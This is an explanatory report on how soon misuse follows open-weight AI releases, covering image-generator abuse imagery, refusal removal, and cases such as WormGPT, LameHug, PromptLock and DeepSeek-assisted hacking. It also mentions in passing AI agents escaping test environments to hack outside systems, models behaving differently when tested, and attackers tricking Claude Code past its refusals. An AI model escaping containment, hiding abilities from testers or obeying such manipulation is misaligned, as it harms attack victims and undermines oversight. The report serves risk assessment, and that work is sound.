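# How soon misuse follows the release of a capable open-weight AI model

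## What the time between release and harm consists of

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model produces from a given input. A developer can keep the file and let people use the model only through its own online service, which makes it a closed model, or post the file for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Outsiders can run an open-weight model on their own machines and alter it however they like. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that "open-weight" is more accurate than the common term "open source", because most developers publish the weights without the training code or data. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but once the weights are posted, anyone can download them for almost nothing.

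Misuse here means a person's deliberate use of a model to do harm. The measured time between release and misuse depends on the start and end dates chosen. The start date here is the day the weights became downloadable. That day can fall well after the developer announced the model, so counting from the announcement would overstate how long attackers took once they had the weights. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, in mid-August 2026, but at first only trusted partners could use it, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED story that ChinaTechNews reposted. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-wrote, describes what came next: wider access through an online service, then the full weights.

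### Why a release is permanent

A company can open a closed model whenever it likes. It cannot close an open one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that a developer can work with the sites that distribute its weights to stop further downloads, but existing copies stay where they are and their owners can pass them on directly. Takedowns do put off casual users, in the view of Bengio and colleagues; a motivated person will find a copy that somebody saved or reposted. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a sense of the scale. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 whose labels advertised that someone had stripped out the safety measures. The site removed one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, and many others remained in November.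 (The count goes by labels, so it shows how freely such models circulate and little about how dangerous they are.)

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see by default what people do with it, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. The operator of a closed model can read incoming requests and ban accounts. Users of an open-weight model may run it on their own computer, on rented general-purpose servers, or through a company that specialises in hosting models. A specialised host at least knows which model it is running and could help to watch for abuse, but someone who wants to avoid detection can run the model at home.

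The safeguards inside the model itself, chiefly its trained refusals to help with dangerous requests, are easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that removal can take minutes. The same paper points out that this weakness is not specific to open weights, because a closed model has it too if its operator lets customers train it further. However, the operator of a closed model can withdraw the altered version, which the publisher of open weights cannot do. A stronger defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since users cannot restore an ability the model never learned. But Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a user can still give the model the missing information while it runs.

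### Seven dates and what separates them

The end date is harder to choose, because "harm" covers several separate events. A closed model gains a dangerous capability, and an open-weight model matches it. Someone adapts that model to a harmful purpose, and someone makes a first attempt. An attempt succeeds and does real damage, the damage becomes widespread, and at some point the public finds out. Different people control how long each step takes, so a delay at one step is little help in predicting the next.

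| Interval | Who or what sets its length |
|---|---|
| Closed model gains the capability, to open weights match it | Rival developers: their funds, computing power and willingness to publish |
| Open weights match it, to someone adapts the model | The skill and hardware of the most able person who wants to do so |
| Adaptation, to first attempt | The attacker's motive, choice of target and other supplies |
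| First attempt, to first realised harm | The target's defences |
| First realised harm, to harm at scale | The cost of each attack, the number of attackers, and how fast defenders learn |
| Any attempt or harm, to public discovery | Victims, investigators and journalists, and their readiness to publish |

The opening interval, before an open-weight model matches the abilities of a closed one, matters mostly to defenders. Anthropic, a US developer of closed models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (working methods of using a software flaw to break in) from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports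 that an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities arrived within five months. Anthropic competes with that model's developer, Z.ai, so a later section looks at other measurements of the gap. Defenders can use the interval to prepare without knowing its exact length. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a US government report, proposes treating the abilities of closed models as a leading indicator, because open ones are likely to show similar abilities within months or years.

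How long adaptation takes depends on who is doing it. Tse and colleagues sort the possible actors into four tiers. Ordinary users run a model as they find it, with whatever bypass tools others have published. Skilled developers can retrain a model using a single server. Professional teams can rework a model fully and build software around it. A few well-resourced actors have money, data and computers comparable to the original developer's. Although the largest open-weight models require substantial hardware and expertise, the danger doesn't stay confined to the upper tiers for long, because a professional team can strip the safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download. An amateur's preparation time (the time between obtaining a model and being able to cause harm with it) therefore depends less on the amateur's own skill than on when someone better equipped shares a modified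 model. Sharing helps less with hardware, since the amateur still needs a machine that can run the model.

An attacker with a working tool still has to get past the target's defences. Kapoor and colleagues observe that an email filter that catches fraudulent messages does so whether a person or a model wrote them. Companies with offline backups can recover from an attack without paying a ransom, and firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. In software, much depends on the patch gap, the time between a security fix becoming public and its reaching the users who need it. An organisation that installs fixes within days gives an attacker far less opportunity than one that takes a year. These obstacles exist independently of the model, and they are one reason a capable model can circulate for some time before anyone is harmed.

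Misuse can become public after a failed attempt, before any harm occurs, or years after the damage, or never. It is especially hard to discover with open-weight models, because much of what outsiders know about criminal use of AI comes from companies that run closed models, which study activity on their own services and publish some of what they find. No company has equivalent records for a model that someone runs on their own computer. Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as inferring patterns from abuse of comparable closed models or monitoring the altered versions that people post publicly, but they concede that these do not close the gap. There may be fewer known cases for open-weight models than for closed ones only because their misuse is harder to observe.

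The count of misuse excludes incidents that a model causes without anyone asking for them, because they don't follow this sequence. Several serious ones occurred in the summer of 2026. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed cases in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. Nobody had to obtain weights, adapt a model or choose a victim, so these cases don't show how long people with bad intentions take to do those things. An agent can also break out of a laboratory before its developer has released anything, which would make the delay negative. Bengio and colleagues likewise separate malicious use from malfunctions. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, saying there is no substantial evidence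 that it does, though they keep it among the dangers that should stop a release. The distinction depends on the person's intention, so someone who sends an agent to break into a company has misused it, even if the agent goes further than instructed.

### What the figures can and cannot bound

Much of the evidence on this subject gives a lower bound, a value that the truth cannot fall below if the evidence is sound. Three kinds of lower bound are very common, and each applies to a different quantity.

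The number of reported cases is a minimum for the number of misuses. How much higher the actual number is depends on the detection share, the fraction of misuses that become public and are traced to a particular model. Three reports would imply roughly sixty misuses if the share were one in twenty, but six if it were one in two. Good estimates of the share are lacking. Bengio and colleagues describe systematic data on prevalence as limited even for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, where individual cases are plentiful.

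If the evidence is sound, a test score is a minimum for a model's capability. Testers may get more out of the model through elicitation, which means giving it better tools, better instructions or further training. Some models also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so testers can miss a dangerous ability. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own model before release by retraining it for harmful tasks. They say that this yields an upper bound on what an outsider could extract, but it seems better to call the result a higher minimum. It would be an upper bound only if the testers were at least as skilled and patient as every future attacker and had access to every technique yet to be invented. A score is not a reliable minimum if the model saw the test questions during training, because it can then score above its real ability.

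The shortest credible preparation time sets a minimum delay between release and harm. If even the fastest group would need two weeks to set up a model, adapt it and prepare an attack, the model will not have caused such harm in its first week. This minimum is the easiest of the three to overturn, because a single group that is faster than anyone expected would prove it wrong. Such a group might have built its tools around an older model and only need to swap in the new one, or it might have practised on an online version before the weights were released.

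A dated case of misuse sets an upper limit on the delay between release and first misuse. Suppose a developer releases a model's weights on 1 March. On 1 September a security company reports that criminals used the model, and its records date the activity to 1 June. The delay was then at most three months, and it may have been shorter, because someone else may have misused the model in April without anyone noticing. The three months from June to September are the time investigators took to find and report the activity. Adding the two periods together and saying that misuse "took six months" is an easy mistake, especially when a news story gives only the date of the report.

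If a second report later shows activity on 10 April, the upper bound drops from three months to forty days. Further discoveries can only lower it, unless a report turns out to be wrong. With only the June report, if this kind of misuse takes at least two weeks to prepare, the first case happened between 15 March and 1 June. But if the criminals in the June case tried and failed, that case puts an upper bound on the delay before the first attempt, not on the delay before the first harm.

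The same example shows why a quiet period is weak evidence of safety. On 31 August, an observer would have seen six months without reported misuse, even though misuse had begun halfway through that period. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn against reading the lack of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. Taken strictly, this goes a little too far, because a lack of reports is some evidence of safety when detection is good and reports come quickly. A later section calculates how much.

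### Marginal risk and uplift

A criminal may use an open-weight model for something a search engine would have done just as well. This is still misuse, but the release made little difference. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the other tools available. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds for society as a whole, beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

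Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain fraud and 1% succeed. A new model raises their success rate to 3%. The uplift is two percentage points, and the marginal risk is twenty extra frauds a year, or more if the easier method leads more people to try. If banks then add a check that stops most attempts, the marginal risk falls even though the model is as helpful as before. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also starts by estimating the risk without language models, using historical rates and case studies, and then estimates what the models add. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the increase should be an absolute number, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

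Kapoor and colleagues listed what a full assessment of an open release needs: a specific threat and attacker, the existing risk, the existing defences, evidence of what open models add, how easily defenders could respond, and a statement of the assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They said that these gaps did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies were insufficient on their own to show added risk.

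The phrase "beyond what existing models already allow" causes trouble because it sets a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines, a world without modern AI and a world that already contains the riskiest available models, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. If four releases in a row each lead to five more successful attacks a year than the one before, each looks minor compared with its predecessor, but the fourth adds twenty a year compared with the world before any of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

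Developers do reason this way. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that the company published its Inkling models after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. That may well be correct, even if the existing models already pose a good deal of risk. The comparison can affect closed models too. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that six large companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say in their safety policies that they consider risk relative to their competitors' models. If a competitor releases a similar model with weaker protections, these companies may lower their own. Some of the harm that follows an open release could then come through a closed model, and a count of the open model's misuse would not include it.

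## Image generators and sexual abuse imagery

Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, has the clearest record of fast misuse of any open-weight release. Its developer, Stability AI, published the weights in August 2022, and the model could run on a good home computer. Within days, people were making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Analysts first noticed AI-made child sexual abuse imagery the following spring, and about a year after the release they counted thousands of illegal images on one forum in a single month.

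### First misuse and misuse at scale

TechCrunch published the earliest evidence on 24 August 2022, two days after the official release. Its article described threads of generated nude pictures of celebrities on 4chan, a lightly moderated message board where the weights had leaked before the release. Misuse began no more than two days after the official release and may have begun before it, since leaked copies were already circulating. The delay was also only days when counted from the leak.

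For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute searched the model descriptions on two popular sharing sites for models altered to depict a particular real person. They identified almost 35,000, built on Stable Diffusion and on Flux, a later open-weight image model. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of them, and the people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The download count doesn't measure how many images people made, because someone may download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. Many, but not all, of the descriptions signalled a sexual purpose. The total also built up over more than two years, so it shows that misuse reached a large scale but not when it did.

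The dates are better documented for child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and has it removed from the internet. *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), an IWF report, says its analysts first saw AI-generated examples in spring 2023, six to nine months after Stable Diffusion's release. These early pictures had obvious faults. *Generative ML and CSAM*, a technical study of what had made the problem possible, followed on 1 June 2023 from the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child-protection non-profit. Its researchers found that offenders were using the same open models and methods that hobbyists had developed for adult pornography, and they expected images indistinguishable from photographs to be common "in the very near future".

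The prediction proved correct within months. In September 2023, thirteen months after the release, the IWF collected all 20,254 AI-generated images that users posted in a month to one forum on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. Analysts set aside the images that showed no children or were clearly legal and assessed the remaining 11,108. They judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law, and 2,562 of these were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

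Both intervals are upper bounds. IWF began monitoring AI only in early 2023, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), so its analysts were unlikely to notice anything in autumn 2022. September 2023 is when the forum's images were first counted, and the forum may have been just as busy that spring. The forum was also an unusual sample. A few prolific people had posted large batches, and IWF warned that a different forum might have given different results. In a similar 30-day review in spring 2024, IWF found 3,512 criminal images and videos on a dark web forum, according to a Citi Newsroom story. That is 18% more than in the first review, a modest increase given how much the tools improved in that half year.

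### Why the delay was short

Several of the steps between release and harm described in the previous section don't apply to sexual abuse imagery, so the first misuse and the first realised harm are almost the same event. An attacker who uses a model to write a malicious program still has to get it past someone's defences, but a person who makes a sexual image of a classmate has already violated her. Sending the image to others makes the harm worse and requires no further skill. The victim can't block the misuse with a filter or undo the harm by restoring a backup.

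The harm is clearest when the image shows a real person. Offenders have made versions of models that reproduce the likeness of known abuse victims, so new images of a survivor can appear years after the abuse ended. IWF rejects the argument that wholly invented images harm nobody. It also rejects the argument that they might keep offenders away from real children, which it says no evidence supports. It cites a survey in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought direct contact with a child after viewing abuse material. However, the survey covered abuse material in general and can't show whether viewing it caused the contact. The case for counting AI-generated images as harmful doesn't depend on the survey, because so many of them use real children's faces or bodies.

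Equipment caused little delay either. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, notes that ordinary consumer hardware was enough to make realistic explicit images. The required files totaled a couple of gigabytes, and users could run them offline, unobserved. The largest language models need far more expensive machines, which is one reason their misuse may not follow the same timing.

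Most users did not need technical skill, because a few skilled people did the slow work of adapting models and posted the results, which others could use immediately. In 2023 the IWF found just over 100 posts on one forum that claimed to offer models adapted for abuse imagery, and the most popular threads had tens of thousands of views. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 such models on a single forum. These figures do not give a growth rate, because the first counts posts and the second counts models. Euronews' *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (2026) mentions one maker whom other users had thanked more than 3,000 times for a single long video.

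Forums for trading abuse material also provided a ready audience. They existed long before image generators, and several added sections for AI images during 2023. Discussion threads active on the surveyed forum that September had about 262,000 views. However, IWF thought that perhaps the vast majority of these communities had no interest in AI images, and it reported that some users verbally abused others for posting them. Even if only a minority wanted the tool, they could produce a large number of images, because each user could make as many as they liked.

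IWF calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate sexual abuse imagery. Its analysts saw forum members advise each other to avoid online services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because the operator might keep records and identify them. Some forums banned people who used such services. This is good evidence that monitoring deters at least the cautious offenders, and that many of them would have made fewer images if every capable model had been closed. It is weaker evidence about people outside these forums. Schoolchildren who make fake nudes of classmates mostly use simple apps and websites, and they may not know or care which model the tool uses.

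At first, the number of images overstated the marginal risk, because fakes were not new. The IWF had long been seeing crude edits and face-swapped pictures of well-known children. Some of the people who misused Stable Diffusion in its first week could have produced something similar with older software. The release made such images easier to produce in large numbers, but that effect took longer to appear.

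### Video repeated the pattern

A second round began in 2025, when developers released several open-weight models that generate video. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, they became popular with offenders "instantly". The count of AI-generated abuse videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The Japan Times reports 1,286 for the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024, so more than a third of the 2025 videos had appeared by the end of June.

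This looks faster than the first round, in which about a year passed between the release and the first count in the thousands. It may have been faster because by 2025 the forums had AI sections, and their members already knew how to run and alter models and had only to replace one file with another. However, part of the difference comes from better observation, since trained analysts were searching for this material in 2025 and nobody was in 2022. IWF says only that the new models "may" have contributed to the rise, and its yearly totals aren't broken down by model, so they can't be used to calculate how long after a given model's release the misuse began. At most, the evidence suggests that large-scale misuse of some of these models probably took months, but less than a year, to follow their release.

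### What the counts measure

The following table gives IWF's yearly totals for realistic imagery. The 2024 figure for still images is IWF's two-year total of 15,036 minus the other figures. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Period | Reports with AI abuse imagery | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | – | – |
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
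| January to June 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

In 2025, reports more than doubled and the number of videos rose sharply, but the number of still images fell by about a third. Analysts told IWF that some makers had moved from pictures to video, which could explain the drop. Another possible explanation is a change in where the analysts searched, which IWF lists among the factors that influence its totals.

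The drop also changes how the latest figures should be read. In October 2026, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), a bdnews24.com story, reported that IWF had assessed 6,310 images in six months, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 total behind that percentage as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in IWF's own annual data. The choice of comparison year matters more than this discrepancy, because 2025 was a low year for still images. If the second half of 2026 matched the first, the annual total would be about 2.8 times that of 2025 but only 1.8 times that of 2024, a large increase in either case.

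The results for 2023 depend heavily on method. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* reports that its hotline processed 51 web addresses with criminal AI images that year, including nine whose images were not realistic. That total excludes the one-month study of a single forum, which found 2,978 criminal images. The units differ, since a web address can hold many images, but the hotline figure alone would have made the problem look tiny. Twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours on the forum study, or about 28 seconds per image assessed, which is effort the hotline does not routinely spend on AI images.

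Reports to the hotline depend heavily on what members of the public happen to find. In the six months covered by the UK Safer Internet Centre's *More people exposed to AI child sexual abuse images and videos* (2024), the public made 78% of the confirmed reports, and 99% of the content was on the open web. Such figures would rarely include offenders who trade privately over encrypted connections. In its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*, IWF warns against treating its findings as a measure of global prevalence. IWF also expects that many more adapted models are in circulation than it can see.

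The counts can also overstate the scale of misuse. One maker may produce many images of the same child, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, so 4,586 images do not imply 4,586 victims or nearly as many offenders. One person making many images in a month can look like a trend. AI images made up only 1% of the 449,298 criminal images that IWF recorded in 2025, although analysts may have mistaken some of the most convincing ones for photographs.

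Report Remove is a British service through which under-18s can ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, the service received 420 reports involving suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Because these reports come from victims, they do not depend on where analysts search, so the rise helps confirm that the problem is growing. However, the count is affected by whether children know about the service and dare to use it, and it includes some fakes made with ordinary editing software.

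These counts contain little information about individual models. A generated image sometimes contains hidden data naming the software that made it, but IWF notes that this data can often be removed entirely. The evidence linking Stable Diffusion to the first wave of abuse is the timing, what offenders wrote in their forums, and the small number of other capable open models in 2022. That evidence is strong enough for the first release, but for the many image models since then, the detection share must be close to zero. Someone could have misused a new image model on the day it was released, and the image would appear in IWF's totals months later without the model's name.

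## Language models: documented misuse from 2019 to mid-2026

Much less misuse has been documented for language models than for image generators. When investigators could tie misuse to a particular open-weight model, it usually came to light six months to two years after the model's release, and investigators could show little damage. The best-known fast case was ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that appeared three weeks after the release of the model it used. It turned out to be university research.

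### From GPT-2 to WormGPT, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it, in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it first published only a small version and released larger ones in stages until November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, describes the pauses between releases as time to weigh risks and benefits.

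OpenAI used part of that time to look for misuse. When it published the full model, it reported that it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 to help with spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had retrained the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

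OpenAI kept looking for misuse of GPT-2 after releasing it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its paper on the successor GPT-3, describes how staff monitored forums where people discuss fraud, malware and disinformation. They saw fewer experiments after the first burst of interest in spring 2019 and no successful deployments. Because state hackers don't post their plans on forums, OpenAI also asked professional threat analysts, who had noticed no change in the operations that might have gained from a language model. The analysts thought such models weren't worth much investment yet because the text was hard to steer and no better than what attackers could already produce.

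Neither method would have caught a spammer who used GPT-2 quietly, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, later stated that nobody had used GPT-2 to cause harm, which is a stronger claim than the search supports. Still, people looked in sensible places for more than a year and found nothing, and they had a good explanation for why.

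EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published the next model, GPT-J, in June 2021. At six billion parameters, it was about four times the size of GPT-2. Its first notorious use came almost a year later. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, spent about three months retraining it on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is full of racist and misogynist abuse. He called the result GPT-4chan and used it to run bots on the same board. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, and Fortune (2022) reported that half of these came in a single 24-hour period. *Automated Trolling*, a university case study, reports that the board's users took a few days to realize they were arguing with bots, after which Kilcher adjusted the bots and sent them back in.

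Kilcher called it a prank and challenged his critics to name a concrete harm, or one that GPT-2 or plain GPT-J could not have caused. The comparison with those models is a fair point about marginal risk, since the board already had plenty of abuse. His demand for a concrete harm is weaker, because he made it within days of publishing the model. People downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face disabled access, and others reposted it elsewhere. Nobody knows what most of the people who downloaded it did with it.

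Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, but anyone could download the weights from 3 March, when someone posted them on 4chan. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta to warn that the leak could help with fraud, malware and harassment. Documented crimes involving the leaked files are much harder to find than warnings about them. The leak's effect was probably more indirect. Hobbyists used the files to learn how to retrain and shrink such models on cheap hardware. That knowledge helped later users, good and bad, but it can't be counted as a specific case of misuse.

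The first well-known criminal product, WormGPT, arrived that summer and used the older GPT-J. It was a chatbot for people who wanted the help with malware and scams that ChatGPT would refuse to give. Information Security Buzz dates its appearance on a hacking forum to June 2023, two years after GPT-J's release. Tom's Hardware's *WormGPT Might Become Hackers' New Best Imaginary Friend* gives the price as 60 euros a month or 550 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs tracked down its maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, for Krebs on Security's *Meet the Brains Behind the Malware-Friendly AI Chat Service ‘WormGPT’* (2023). The programmer told him that about 200 customers had paid so far and that he had begun to restrict what they could do because some were trying to make ransomware. The service shut down in August 2023.

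Nobody has publicly identified a victim of WormGPT. The evidence linking it to GPT-J is second-hand, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that the claim of special training on malware comes from the man selling WormGPT. His customers may have paid for little more than an old model that didn't refuse requests. Later in 2023, Sophos, a British security company, searched four criminal forums and found several imitators of WormGPT, some of which forum members accused of being scams. Many members thought language models in general were overrated and no good for writing malware.

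### Military research, propaganda and spyware, 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT. Their June 2024 paper described a system for handling military intelligence and answering questions. It appeared eleven months after Meta released Llama 2, or fifteen after the first LLaMA leaked. Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company called the model outdated and its role irrelevant. It is doubtful that this case counts as misuse, because breaking a licence is not in itself a harm and there is no sign that anyone used ChatBIT in an operation.

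A clearer case is CopyCop, a Russian network of websites that pose as local news outlets in Western countries and publish invented or slanted stories. Recorded Future, a US threat-intelligence company, reported in September 2025 that the network had previously relied on Western AI services but was now writing articles on its own machines, using versions of Llama 3 altered to remove refusals. Meta had published Llama 3 in April 2024, so the delay was at most seventeen months. In December 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organisation behind the network and stated that the group had built its own server for AI tools so that foreign hosts could not block it. The Treasury did not name the model, but if the server was already running Llama 3, the delay may have been only about eight months. CopyCop's operators already had sites, writers' personas and money, and the model let them produce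 text cheaply and in quantity from a source that nobody could switch off. How many readers believed the stories is unknown.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware emailed to government officials. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. LameHug sent plain-language requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published eight months earlier, and ran the commands it returned. The commands listed the computer's hardware and network details and copied its documents. A competent programmer could have written them in advance, as spyware authors have done for decades. The attackers may have hoped that varying the commands between machines would make them harder for antivirus software to recognise. It isn't clear that the method worked on any victim.

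LameHug also did not need downloadable weights. It used Qwen through Hugging Face's hosting service, which could in principle have blocked its access.

### PromptLock, the false alarm

OpenAI published two open-weight models called gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. On 26 August the Slovak security company ESET announced it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used the smaller gpt-oss model to write its attack scripts on the victim's machine. A three-week delay would have been by far the shortest on record for a serious attack tool.

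ESET had cautioned that PromptLock looked like a trial version and that it had not seen the program in a real attack, but many headlines left that out. Within about a week, researchers at New York University explained that they had built the program to study how such ransomware might work. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files, where ESET found it. ESET corrected its report.

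PromptLock isn't misuse by the definition used here, because nobody meant to harm anyone. But a skilled team had a working prototype on a new model within three weeks, probably because it had designed most of the system beforehand and could put the new model into it. A criminal group with the same preparation might be as quick, although it would still have to get the program onto a victim's computer.

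Anyone who added PromptLock to a list of incidents on 26 August and never rechecked the entry would still have a false three-week delay in their data. The researchers behind PromptLock were happy to come forward, but the author of a file that is really a student's experiment or a security firm's test may never do so.

### DeepSeek and Chinese hackers

The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a strong and cheap reasoning model, in January 2025. About two weeks later, the Israeli security company Check Point reported that criminals were sharing tricks for getting DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models to produce malicious code. This is the shortest gap between release and signs of criminal interest for any of these models. Check Point described people experimenting but did not identify any victims.

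Much more serious claims followed in August 2026, in a Bloomberg story that NDTV ran as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, told Bloomberg that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. The firm had obtained scripts and logs that showed hackers using DeepSeek at several stages of an attack. One group, Grimfengxi, used it to write exploits, and another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was "likely" DeepSeek.

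The doubling is the most quoted figure in this record, but it is weak evidence of R1's effect. TeamT5 gave neither a starting date nor a number of attacks, and Chinese hacking was already growing fast before R1 existed. According to the Daily Herald's *China’s cyber sector amplifies Beijing’s hacking of US targets*, the US security company CrowdStrike detected more than 330 hacks by suspected Chinese government actors in 2024, more than twice the 2023 figure. A later doubling therefore doesn't show what DeepSeek added. The AI may well have contributed, since the logs are direct evidence that hackers found it useful, but we can't use them to separate its effect from that of more staff, contractors or orders from above.

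A second group of victims came to light in June 2026, when the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held attackers' logs, exploits and stolen source code. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks on government and financial systems* (2026) reports that the attackers had taken employee data from a Thai government system, credentials from an Afghan one, and passwords through a payment platform. They used the open-weight model DeepSeek-v4-pro and Anthropic's closed programming tool, Claude Code, to rework exploits, plan ways past defences and build phishing pages. This is the best evidence of realised harm in a campaign that used an open-weight model, but it isn't clear how much of the damage the attackers could have done with only one of the two systems, or with neither.

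The most detailed account concerns a single hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. Unit 42 could reconstruct his working day because his AI agent, in response to a command, had started a file server in his home directory, which exposed his keys, scripts and logs to the open internet. On 7 May 2026 he set DeepSeek to work through Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model use a computer, but none of the model's attacks succeeded. It first picked a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit, found 84 installations and gave up when the only vulnerable one lacked a setting that the exploit needed. It then looked for a better target by itself and chose n8n, an automation tool with about 25,000 exposed installations in China. It sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three vulnerable versions, but their forms required a login.

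The same hacker had more success working manually. He stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix equipment and ran commands on eleven servers that used Marimo, a programming tool. All the harm that Unit 42 confirmed came from this manual work. Unit 42 still concludes that AI let him "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of his campaigns, and estimates that the model did hundreds of hours of target research in minutes. These findings can both be true, because faster research does no damage if the attack then fails. Unit 42 also argues that the failures were narrow and that the attacks would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. That is plausible, though a human attacker would have faced the same locked forms.

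### Why attackers often chose closed models

For most of these years, attackers who wanted a good model could use a closed one. By January 2025, hackers were using Google's Gemini to work faster, though not to carry out new kinds of attack, according to Lazzaro (2025), in *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks—yet*. That September, according to Anthropic, Chinese state-backed hackers tricked Claude Code into attacking about 30 companies and government agencies with little human help. No case with an open-weight model at the time came close in scale. The Bloomberg story carried by NDTV reports that a Chinese seller of hacking software asked ChatGPT for help decrypting an employee's Signal messages after a break-in at a Western think tank. It also reports that another group posed as an engineer testing security to get Claude Code's help in moving through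 a Taiwanese technology company's network.

Closed services have drawbacks for criminals. The main one, which security researcher Saxe describes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, is that even an attacker who gets past the refusals leaves a record of methods and targets on someone else's computers. In the Zhuhai hacker's case, for example, OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused his improper requests and had disabled an account it believes was his before Unit 42 contacted the company. Saxe argues that this deterrent held until mid-2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that many programmers rated close to the best closed ones. An attacker could now remove its refusals and run it privately on eight high-end chips.

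His argument is sound on motive, but Chinese hackers' choices suggest that price and convenience matter at least as much as secrecy. TeamT5's researchers had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model more powerful than DeepSeek's, and thought hackers found it too expensive to run. They attributed DeepSeek's popularity to its low cost and weak safeguards. The Zhuhai hacker sent his requests to DeepSeek's own servers, where the company could have read them, instead of running the model privately.

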